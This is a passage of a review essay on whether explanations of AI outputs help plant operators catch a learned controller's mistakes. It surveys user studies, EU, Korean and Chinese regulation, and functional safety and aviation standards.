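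One model used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other judged whether a sentence from a film review was favourable. Without explanations, students correctly predicted about 71% of the model's outputs for census records and 63% for reviews. LIME raised the figure for census records by 11 percentage points, but none of the other four methods clearly helped with either kind of data. When the researchers grouped the results by test instead of by kind of data, explanations based on a similar known case improved predictions for altered inputs by 9.5 points. Showing several kinds of explanation together did not clearly help.

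Two of the 20 overlapping comparisons showed a clear improvement, and chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5% threshold. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

One failure shows why an explanation of a familiar case may not apply to a new one. The model had classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as favourable. After the researchers changed several words, it classified the review as unfavourable, and only 7 of 13 responses predicted this, even with explanations. One explanation was a rule that depended on the word "bittersweet", so it didn't apply once that word was gone. Similarly, an explanation of the cooling valve at a flow of 60 is little help to an operator at a flow of 10.

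Many of the altered reviews used wording that no real reviewer would choose, so the experiment included some inputs unlike the training data. But Hase and Bansal did not test whether explanations worked less well on those inputs than on natural ones.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions. Plant managers therefore can't choose an explanation method by asking operators which one they find clearest. Similarly, the ratings that engineers and psychologists gave Hierarchical Causal Abduction may not indicate how well it helps operators predict a model's decisions.

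### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Being able to predict a model's output can even make its mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. Some could see the model's formula, and others saw only its result. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight.

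People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature version's results. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price.

The researchers then showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels.

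The researchers suggest two causes. People who could see the formula had just predicted its inflated price fairly well, and that number may have raised their own estimates. People who couldn't see it predicted a lower price because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and this mistake helped their own estimates. The formula may also have taken up so much attention that people overlooked the layout.

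A later experiment tested the second cause. It left out the prediction step and told half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Among participants who weren't told this, those who saw the formula again corrected the price less than those who didn't see it. Participants who were told corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

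An operator who had memorized the cooling tree could have a similar problem. They would expect the valve to be at 20% whenever the flow was below 45, so its position during a start-up would not prompt them to check the reactor. The message that helped in the experiment only alerted people that the case was unusual, without giving reasons for the model's output. An out-of-distribution score could do the same in a plant.

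The participants were members of the public judging apartments, and operators know far more about their process than those participants knew about apartments. The study also supports reading a model before deployment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design the misleading apartments because they saw from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms. An engineer reviewing a controller could find inputs that it would handle badly in the same way.

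### When the output is wrong

Explanations of single outputs can also discourage correction. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs and an algorithm's scores. Three scores were accurate, and the other three were 40% too low. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were wrong, the ratings of people who received explanations stayed closer to them.

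People moved away from a wrong score partly because it violated their expectations, but the explanations did not make that more likely. This is worrying for unconsidered conditions, in which operators have few reliable expectations. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) found in five hiring experiments with 1,403 students and personnel staff that explanations did not offset the harm from wrong advice (*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*).

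In an experiment with 160 people, *Don't be Fooled* (2024) found that incorrect explanations of correct advice taught people faulty reasoning, which they kept using after the AI's help ended. An operator who often read that the cooling valve was following the temperature, when it was really following the flow, could learn the wrong rule even if every valve position was correct.

### Average effects and the role of feedback

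*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. Adding explanations to AI outputs improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which means the average person who received explanations would do better than about 54% of those who received only the outputs. The improvement was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The gain did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

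Haag's average shows that adding an explanation doesn't generally produce much better decisions. The average covers whole tasks, so it doesn't measure whether explanations help people catch errors.

Defenders of explanations can reasonably reply that most experiments give people no chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Researchers told participants the correct answer after each case in only 10 of the studies.

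| | Combined performance, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

With feedback, people may learn which explanations accompany good advice. No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could account for the result. The interval for explanations with feedback also includes zero.

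Plant operators get feedback, sometimes over years, but Berger and colleagues point out that learning is harder when feedback is noisy or delayed. Operators also learn from steady production how far to rely on the model under those conditions, but this doesn't show them whether its explanations are a good guide during a start-up.

### Factory inspectors and radiologists

The best industrial evidence that explanations help operators comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, each alongside a picture of a faultless board. All the workers saw an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the AI suspected a defect.

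The workers with heatmaps had a balanced accuracy of 96.3% (the average of their accuracy on faultless and defective boards), compared with 88.6% for the others. Both groups took about five seconds per picture. The AI alone scored 95.6%, slightly below the workers with heatmaps. The workers without heatmaps would have done considerably better by always accepting the AI's classification.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists looking for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the two groups of professionals responded very differently to the AI's mistakes.

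| | Followed the AI when it was right | Overruled the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% |

The factory workers became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, while the radiologists mostly became more inclined to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. One likely reason is that a factory worker can look at the marked spot, compare it with the faultless board and see whether a part is missing. It is harder for a radiologist to tell whether the AI is right by looking again at a faint shadow on an X-ray.

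The radiologists' average improved because the AI was usually right. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, the change in correct decisions, in percentage points, is

9.7 × (1 − p) − 6.9 × p

Here 9.7 is the gain when the AI is right and 6.9 is the loss when it is wrong. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on five of the 50 X-rays, so p was 10% and the heatmaps produced a net gain of about 8 points. If the AI got worse and people kept responding in the same way, the gain would disappear when p reached 58%. The cooling model is wrong at every start-up, so an explanation with this effect would help its operators for the rest of the year but mislead them at start-up, when they most need to intervene.

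The factory result rests on few mistakes too. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it misjudged only five of the 200 circuit boards, with three false alarms and two missed defects. Senoner and colleagues note that dust or different lighting can cause errors, but they don't describe testing either condition separately. An AI's judgment of a still picture is also much easier to check than a valve movement whose effects may take minutes to appear.

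### Operators of moving processes

Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to plant operation in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. In two experiments, people supervised a changing process with an AI's help, and one group learned beforehand about a specific weakness of the AI. That group performed better, particularly when the AI made a mistake, and trusted the AI no less after using it.

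This is encouraging and suggests that operators may benefit more from knowing where a system fails than from reading why it produced each output. But developers can only warn operators about weaknesses they know of, so the warnings won't cover conditions the developers didn't consider.

Human-factors researchers have also studied automation transparency, the use of displays that show operators what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson have tested such displays in nuclear control-room simulators, and Koen van de Merwe and colleagues have studied them in ship collision avoidance. Van de Merwe's group reviewed 17 experiments and found a general trend towards better situation awareness and performance, without extra workload when operators supervised a system or responded to its proposals. The effects varied with the task and the display's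 design.

These results support the first view, and they come from settings much closer to a plant than apartment pricing is. However, the designers of such displays usually know the automation's logic and can show it directly. With a learned controller, software has to estimate the reasons for a decision, and the estimate may be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

### Reliance, workload and time

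People over-rely on an AI when they accept output they should have rejected. In experiments for a thesis, Zhang found that people are especially likely to do this when decisions are hard and after repeated use of the AI. An unexpected action during a start-up meets both conditions, because the operator faces a difficult decision after months of good advice. However, Zhang's participants were lay users doing simple tasks, and trained operators may be more sceptical.

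Three experiments in *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* found that explanations helped people retrace a system's reasoning but made the task more complex. Letting people adjust the recommendations improved their trust, understanding and compliance, though more compliance is an advantage only when the recommendation is right.

It is unclear how large the extra burden would be in a control room. Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024) reviewed 44 articles on experiments with experts and found too little research to say how AI advice affects mental workload. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* reports that there is still no reliable way to measure mental workload across different workplaces. Questionnaires interrupt the work or depend on memory, and sensors that record brain activity are intrusive and react to movement.

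Time limits what an explanation can do, even if the operator understands it. A driver with a second or two before a collision can't read one. In the reactor example, the monitor would switch to the fallback four minutes after the temperature reached 165 °C. If the software took one minute to produce the explanation and the operator took another to notice and read it, two minutes would remain to check the instruments and act. The factory workers needed only five seconds per picture, but they were already looking at the board and had only two possible answers.

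### Correct explanations that operators can't use

Developers often design explanations to answer their own question of how the inputs produced the output, but an operator mainly needs to know whether to intervene and what to do. Three true messages about the cooling valve show the difference.

| Message | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Flow −37.5, temperature +7.5" | Very little without knowing the baseline and the method |
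| "The valve closed because the flow is low" | Check the flow meter |
| "The flow is outside the model's tested range. Take manual control of cooling." | Act at once |

The second message gives the kind of reason that most supporters of explanation have in mind. An operator who checks the meter will find that the flow really is 10 and may conclude that the model is right. Only someone who remembers the unreacted material would see the mistake. Explanations are therefore most useful when the operator knows something relevant that the model doesn't, as the Siemens workers did when they could see that a marked part was in place.

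The third message doesn't explain how the model arrived at 20%. A plant could produce it with a range check and an instruction written in advance, without any explanation method. But the message would not appear with a new catalyst, because the readings would look ordinary. An explanation might help a little more in that case. An operator who read that the model expected normal heat at a flow of 60 could notice that the reactor was behaving differently.

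The most useful display would probably combine a warning about unfamiliar conditions, a short reason that the operator can check, and a safe action. Experiments have rarely tested these separately, so it is unclear whether the reason adds anything to the other two.

### The missing test

Few experiments have included conditions outside a system's operating domain, and those that did used tasks far removed from industry.

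| Task | Participants | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of two classifiers | 32 students | Some film reviews with unnatural wording |
| Estimating apartment prices | 3,800 members of the public | A few apartments with unusual layouts |
| Rating job applicants | 218 people | None reported, since the researchers lowered three scores |
| Inspecting circuit boards | 48 factory workers | None reported |
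| Reading chest X-rays | 113 radiologists | None reported |
| Supervising a changing process | Participants in two experiments | A weakness that the researchers already knew about |

None of these experiments put experienced plant operators in charge of a learned controller in a condition its developers had overlooked. Supporters of explanations can fairly say that students and online volunteers lack the knowledge that makes a reason useful, and that the Siemens result shows what experts can do with explanations. Sceptics can answer that the radiologists were experts too, and that in the apartment experiments, which came closest to testing unfamiliar conditions, seeing the model's formula made its mistakes harder to correct.

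A trial could settle much of this on the simulators that plants use to train operators. It would randomly assign experienced operators to four groups, all supervising the same learned controller:

- The controller's actions alone
- The actions and a warning when conditions are unfamiliar
- The actions and an explanation
- The actions, the warning and the explanation

All four groups would first practise in ordinary conditions and learn how each case turned out. In a similar sequence in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI's classifications of time series for 20 rounds with feedback, then 20 without. The operators would then face a condition that a separate team had chosen and kept secret from the developers of the controller, the warning and the explanations.

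The simulator would pause before each important action, and some operators would predict what the controller would do next. Others would work without interruption, because the apartment experiments suggest that making a prediction can affect later judgement. The surprising action would be right for half the operators and wrong for the rest, so a display that made people cancel everything would not look like a success. The researchers would record whether each operator responded correctly, how long the response took and whether the process stayed within its limits. They could also ask operators what caused the action, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) did in a randomised study of 70 people.

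Some operators should receive a plausible explanation unrelated to the controller's calculation. If they did as well as operators who received the real explanation, the benefit would come from closer attention or greater confidence, not from the content of the real explanation.

The main obstacle to the trial is recruiting enough operators. Suppose 60% respond correctly without explanations and 80% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold, the trial would need about 82 operators in each group. It would need more to compare right and wrong actions separately, or to find out whether explanations add anything to a warning. The Siemens study could recruit only 56 workers, the entire available shift. Testing each operator on several overlooked conditions would reduce the number needed, but after the first one they would be watching for the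 next. Several plants would therefore probably have to share the trial.

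## What the law requires to be explained

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires companies to keep records, inform users and make human oversight possible, and it gives some people a right to an explanation. Most of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the EU postponed them in July 2026. The Act doesn't ban opaque models, and no clause clearly entitles an operator to know why a valve has just closed.

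### Which industrial systems count as high-risk

Industrial AI can be high-risk under two annexes of the EU AI Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts and pressure equipment. AI in one of these products is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Chemical production isn't in Annex III, so the Act covers AI in a chemical plant mainly through the equipment that contains it.

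The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI that serves only to optimise performance, automate work or add convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

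Under this definition, the status of the cooling model is uncertain even if it belongs to a product that the Act covers. Its purpose is to run the process, so its status depends on what happens when it fails. The supplier could argue that an independent shutdown would protect people anyway, or that the model didn't fail or malfunction during the start-up because it computed the function its developers had approved. A court might read "malfunctioning" broadly enough to include an output that is dangerous in the circumstances, but the text doesn't settle this. A plant that follows Koelemij's rule and keeps AI out of every safety function may therefore have no obligations to its operators under the high-risk rules, even though they would still face unexpected valve movements.

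### Records, instructions and oversight

The Act divides most duties between the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. The deployer usually employs the operator on shift.

Article 12 of the *EU AI Act* requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records have to help companies identify dangerous situations, monitor the system after sale and supervise its operation. The article lists the minimum contents of a record only for remote biometric identification. Suppliers of other high-risk systems have to decide what is appropriate to the system's purpose. For the cooling model, one supplier might store everything investigators need to rerun a decision, while another might store only the valve commands and claim that this was enough. Article 12 also doesn't require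 developers to create readable intermediate results like those that helped the Tempe investigators.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. At that minimum, a plant that starts up four times a year would have records of about two start-ups.

Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and use it properly. "Interpret" could mean knowing that an output of 20% refers to the valve opening, or it could mean knowing why the model produced that value. Recital 72 supports the more demanding reading, because it states that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. But recitals only guide interpretation and create no duties of their own.

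The provider must also supply correct and comprehensible instructions that cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, "where applicable", any technical means of explaining an output. AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explanation techniques among the practices that can help providers comply with these clauses. A SHAP display would therefore be one way to comply, but the Act doesn't require one. An unfaithful display might breach the requirement of correct information, though the Act contains no test of faithfulness.

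Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger people, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Developers can't excuse a missing warning by saying they never thought of a condition, if they should have. Process engineers know that reactors start up at low flow, so a manual without a warning about start-up would be hard to defend. It is less clear whether developers should have foreseen a new catalyst. Article 13 doesn't require a warning about a condition that a competent developer could not have foreseen.

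Article 14 comes nearest to the problem of surprise. Providers have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies and "unexpected performance"
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
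- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 doesn't say how to measure whether oversight is effective. It sets no detection rate or response time and doesn't require a trial with operators. A provider could try to meet the clause on over-reliance with a page in the manual or a training course, but operators who know about the tendency may still over-rely on the system. The radiologists who received heatmaps overruled wrong outputs less often than those without them, and Article 14 would not have required the supplier to find this out.

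Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The omnibus kept this duty in Article 26 but weakened a more general one in Article 4. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not, knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support such knowledge, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

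None of this commits the EU to one of the three views. The omnibus names unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency as separate risks. Article 15 addresses some of the unpredictability by requiring systems to withstand errors and faults, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. A provider could put most of its effort into runtime monitors and fallbacks, but would still have to write instructions and support human oversight.

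### A personal right that leaves out the control room

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline and doesn't specify how much of the model's workings the explanation must cover.

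Article 86 also excepts point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* confirms that this exception removes safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A household that lost its heating because of such a component couldn't use Article 86 to ask why. The article also doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product.

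Even without the exception, Article 86 would rarely help an operator, since closing a valve isn't a decision about a person. Annex III does include AI that companies use to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or to help decide whom to dismiss. An operator dismissed on the basis of an AI assessment could therefore be entitled to an explanation of the dismissal, but not of the valve movement that led to it.

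Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anybody can rely on the right to an explanation yet.

### The new dates

Accounts of the omnibus give different dates because it passed in stages. Negotiators reached a political agreement in May 2026. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. Their presidents signed the Regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

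| High-risk systems | Original date for the main duties | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the law. Most were still unfinished in October 2026. Without them, there is no agreed test for a phrase such as "sufficiently transparent".

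Many systems will be exempt from the duties for much longer. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A controller first sold to a private gas company in November 2027 could still be on sale in 2035, with no obligation to record its decisions. The exemption ends only if the design changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to leave an old design alone even when they know how to improve it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

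### What the machinery rules ask for

The omnibus treats machinery differently from other products. It moved the machinery law from Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly, to Section B, where they apply only through each sector's own law. The European Commission must therefore add AI requirements to the machinery law through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament and the Council can block. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

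The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Articles 12 to 14, and its rules on quality management, stored logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Article 26 is not included, so an employer's duties to appoint competent overseers and keep logs will not automatically apply to AI in machinery, although general workplace safety law still will.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will take effect earlier, replacing an older directive on 20 January 2027. Its Annex III (not to be confused with the AI Act's Annex III) has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why".

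That is the plainest statement of the first view in either law, but it appears in a list of ergonomic principles meant to reduce discomfort, fatigue and stress "under the intended conditions of use". A start-up that nobody intended the controller to handle may fall outside those conditions. More generally, the annex's requirements apply to conditions that the manufacturer foresaw and to foreseeable abnormal situations. The clause also contains no test of whether the stated reason is the real one.

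The Machinery Regulation's clause on reasons applies only "where relevant", but its rules on limits, which follow the third view, have no such qualifier. A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings of a safety function if this could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

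Self-evolving machines must also allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions made by their software. The data must remain available for a year, twice the AI Act's minimum, but only so that an authority can check whether the machine complies with the law. A separate rule requires manufacturers of all machinery, whether or not it learns, to enable a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale. Each upload must stay on record for five years, so investigators should at least be able to tell which version was running.

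The Regulation requires driverless mobile machines to have a remote supervisory function that alerts a person to "unforeseen or dangerous situations". This is the closest either law comes to requiring a warning about unconsidered conditions. The machine still has to detect that something is wrong, which the Cruise car failed to do. The supervisor may only stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position.

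The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the special requirements apply to models that stopped learning before sale. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that the term includes these models, because training has already given them the complexity and unpredictability that worry regulators. This reading would cover the danger posed by the cooling model, which never changed after its developers approved it. But the Regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, which suggests a machine that keeps changing in use. A manufacturer whose model is frozen could therefore reasonably argue that the special requirements don't apply.

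### A forklift that fails to brake

*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Social Europe, 2026), by Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes a hypothetical near miss. A forklift has an AI system that should detect an imminent collision and apply the emergency brake. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver stops the truck by hand just in time. The system gives no warning that it has failed and leaves no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

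Which duties apply depends mainly on when the manufacturer sold the forklift.

| Date of sale | Record of the AI's decision | Information for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 January 2027 | No AI-specific duty | General instructions and warnings |
| From 20 January 2027 | Kept for one year for the authorities, if the AI is self-evolving | Planned actions and reasons, if the AI is self-evolving |
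| After the delegated act applies, by 2 August 2028 | Logs on the model of the AI Act, if the AI is high-risk | Instructions on limits and foreseeable risks, and support for oversight, if the AI is high-risk |

The rules in force in each period would not clearly entitle the driver to a warning at the critical moment. The duty to communicate planned actions doesn't cover this case, because the system had not planned to brake. The Machinery Regulation requires a warning signal for dangerous faults in unsupervised machines, but this forklift had a driver. Software also usually can't warn about a person it hasn't recognised. A separate check, such as comparing the first sensor's readings with those of a second, might have detected the problem.

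A record would be more useful because, if it included the sensor data and the AI's classification, investigators could tell whether the camera had missed the worker or the software had misclassified an adequate image. Finding out why the software misclassified the image might also require access to the model and its training data. But neither the Machinery Regulation nor Article 12 gives the driver or a safety representative a right to see the record, so restoring the AI Act's direct application wouldn't by itself give Ståhl and Romani everything they ask for.

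The word "self-evolving" could also determine whether the delegated act covers the forklift. The AI brake is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent collisions. To be high-risk, it must also belong to a product that needs an outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation always requires one for self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. Devices that detect people are on another list, and a manufacturer can assess its own products on that list if it follows suitable harmonised standards. The recitals of the European Union's omnibus suggest that AI can still be high-risk when the manufacturer has this choice, but the law is less clear than it should be for an emergency brake.

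Regardless of these classifications, errors in the logic of a machine's control system must not lead to hazardous situations. Under this rule, which is also in the older directive, an authority could find that the forklift breaks the law even if nobody explains the AI's decision. But it would have to show that the error came from the control system, which is hard without a record.

### The dispute over simplification

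The EU defends the omnibus partly by arguing that standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that companies would have had to spend heavily on requirements nobody had yet turned into testable criteria. This argument is stronger for explanations than for most safety measures. If the law had forced suppliers to add explanations in August 2026, many would probably have chosen whichever method was easiest to install, without knowing whether it was faithful or helped operators catch errors.

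The other argument is about duplication, since a forklift maker would have had to apply two regulations to the same brake. According to the omnibus, a single set of machinery rules would encourage innovation without lowering protection. ERTICO, an organisation that promotes smart transport, welcomes the result as more proportionate in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

Unions doubt that the duplication was serious. The AI Act already let manufacturers combine its risk and quality checks with those required by other laws, as the omnibus states. Before the agreement, industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, asked for evidence that the existing arrangement placed a disproportionate burden on manufacturers. The omnibus says only that the two laws "might lead to overlaps", and its recital on machinery gives no estimate of the cost. After the agreement, industriAll Europe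 called the move a major regulatory gap. It also complained that earlier negotiations had cut the number of machinery categories that need an outside assessment from 25 to six.

Social Europe's article calls the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo". Most of the wait comes from the postponement rather than from moving machinery to Section B, because the AI Act's high-risk duties would not have applied to machinery until 2 August 2028 even if machinery had stayed where it was. The article also says that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. That is fair for data quality and quality management, but it overlooks the regulation's rules on recording decisions and communicating reasons.

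The unions' concern about 2028 is better founded. If the Commission is late or leaves something out, no directly applicable rule will cover what is missing. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but as Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard can show how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one.

### South Korea and China

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, legally entitles people to an explanation on request when an automated decision based on their personal data has a major effect on their rights. Like Article 86, it protects the people a decision concerns, so it is of little use to someone supervising a reactor.

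South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closer to covering industrial control. It applies to "high-impact" AI, which could seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights in fields such as energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport. Companies that supply such AI, or products and services using it, must have a plan for explaining its final results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to train it. They must also provide for human supervision and keep documents on their safety measures. The duty to explain the criteria behind a result is more specific than the EU's requirement that deployers be able to interpret an output, and it has no general exception for energy or water.

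But the Korean duty applies only as far as explanation is technically feasible. A company that controls a pump with a short decision tree can state the exact criteria for every action and therefore must, while one that uses a large neural network can argue that nobody knows how to do the same. So the company that chose the more opaque system may have less to explain, unless regulators also ask whether a readable model would have worked as well, as Rudin proposed.

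## How safety standards and industries apply the requirement

Under laws such as the EU AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, engineers have to work out what an understandable explanation or effective oversight means in practice. Safety standards normally provide that detail, but their coverage of AI is still incomplete. Where they mention explanations, they cover who needs one more fully than how accurate it has to be.

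### What IEC 61508 allows

IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment such as an emergency shutdown working when needed. Its 2010 edition mentions AI in a table of software techniques, and only as a way of correcting faults. It makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Developers can still use it if the safety assessor accepts their reasons, but the standard gives no method for showing that a neural network is good enough.

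Better explanations would not fill this gap, because IEC 61508 relies on checking code against written requirements. Nobody wrote a requirement for the cooling model's output at a flow of 10, so engineers have nothing to check an explanation of that output against.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called TR 5469, notes that some functional safety standards forbid AI outright and most don't deal with it. It is a technical report, so it gives information and sets no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by two questions. One is how far existing methods can assure the technology:

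- **Class I:** developers can apply existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** those standards don't fully apply, but developers can identify the properties the AI needs and find methods to demonstrate them.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods is sufficient.

The three-row cooling tree could probably qualify as Class I, because engineers can treat it as ordinary code. The original cooling network is small enough for formal verification and might qualify as Class II. A large language model that decided when to shut down a reactor would belong in Class III today.

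The other question is what the AI does for the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network decides when to trip the reactor |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make its decisions | A network checks the trip sensors for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A program proposes the trip setting |
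| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The cooling model |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A program predicts when the office boiler needs servicing |

Level C is easy to underestimate. In an earlier example, a shutdown that failed once in 200 demands faced one demand in ten years, which left an unprotected event about every 2,000 years. If the cooling model overheats the reactor at each of four start-ups a year, demands rise to 4.1 a year and the interval falls to about 49 years. Because the plant would then need the shutdown more than once a year, engineers would also have to assess it by its failures per hour. Even if they keep AI out of the safety function, as Koelemij recommends, they still need to examine the AI.

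TR 5469 treats explainability as one property that affects risk, alongside the degree of automation, changes in the environment and the maturity of the technology. According to its introduction, explainability matters because engineers who understand the science linking a system's inputs to its outputs can have a model that is both transparent and sufficiently complete, and can show that it meets functional safety requirements. The cooling tree is transparent but incomplete, because it has no input for unreacted material.

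ISO/IEC TR 5469 also repeats IEC 61508's ranking of ways to reduce risk: safe design first, then protective devices, then information for users. It covers only the second and gives no method for using AI in the other two. An explanation on an operator's screen looks most like information for users, so it falls outside the report's scope and ranks last.

ISO/IEC is developing a successor, TS 22440, that will include requirements. Its third part, *Artificial intelligence*, will give examples of application and was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

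ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) is a specification on explainability for AI in general, written for developers, auditors, regulators and end users. It covers how to evaluate explanations and what role they play in verifying a whole system. A plant could use it to choose an explanation method and plan the tests. However, it isn't a functional safety standard, so following it would not show that a controller had reached any SIL.

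### Aviation's two kinds of explanation

The most detailed requirements for explanations come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its March 2024 guidance separates explanations for people who build, approve or investigate a system from explanations for people who use it. Engineers and investigators want as much detail as possible about how the model works. Pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations they can use during a task, and too much detail could slow them down.

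How much explanation users need depends on how much authority the AI has.

| Level | What the AI does | EASA's example | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the information a person sees | Better display of nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing rules |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggests where to divert | Enough to support the decision |
| 2A | Acts within a fixed division of tasks | Configures the aircraft for landing | Enough to work with the system |
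| 2B | Shares a goal and changes the division of tasks | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | Acts alone, but a person can override it | One person supervises several drones | Enough to decide when to override |
| 3B | Acts with nobody supervising | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

At level 3B, engineers and investigators still need explanations. A passenger on a fully autonomous flight would depend on them to have found any problem beforehand.

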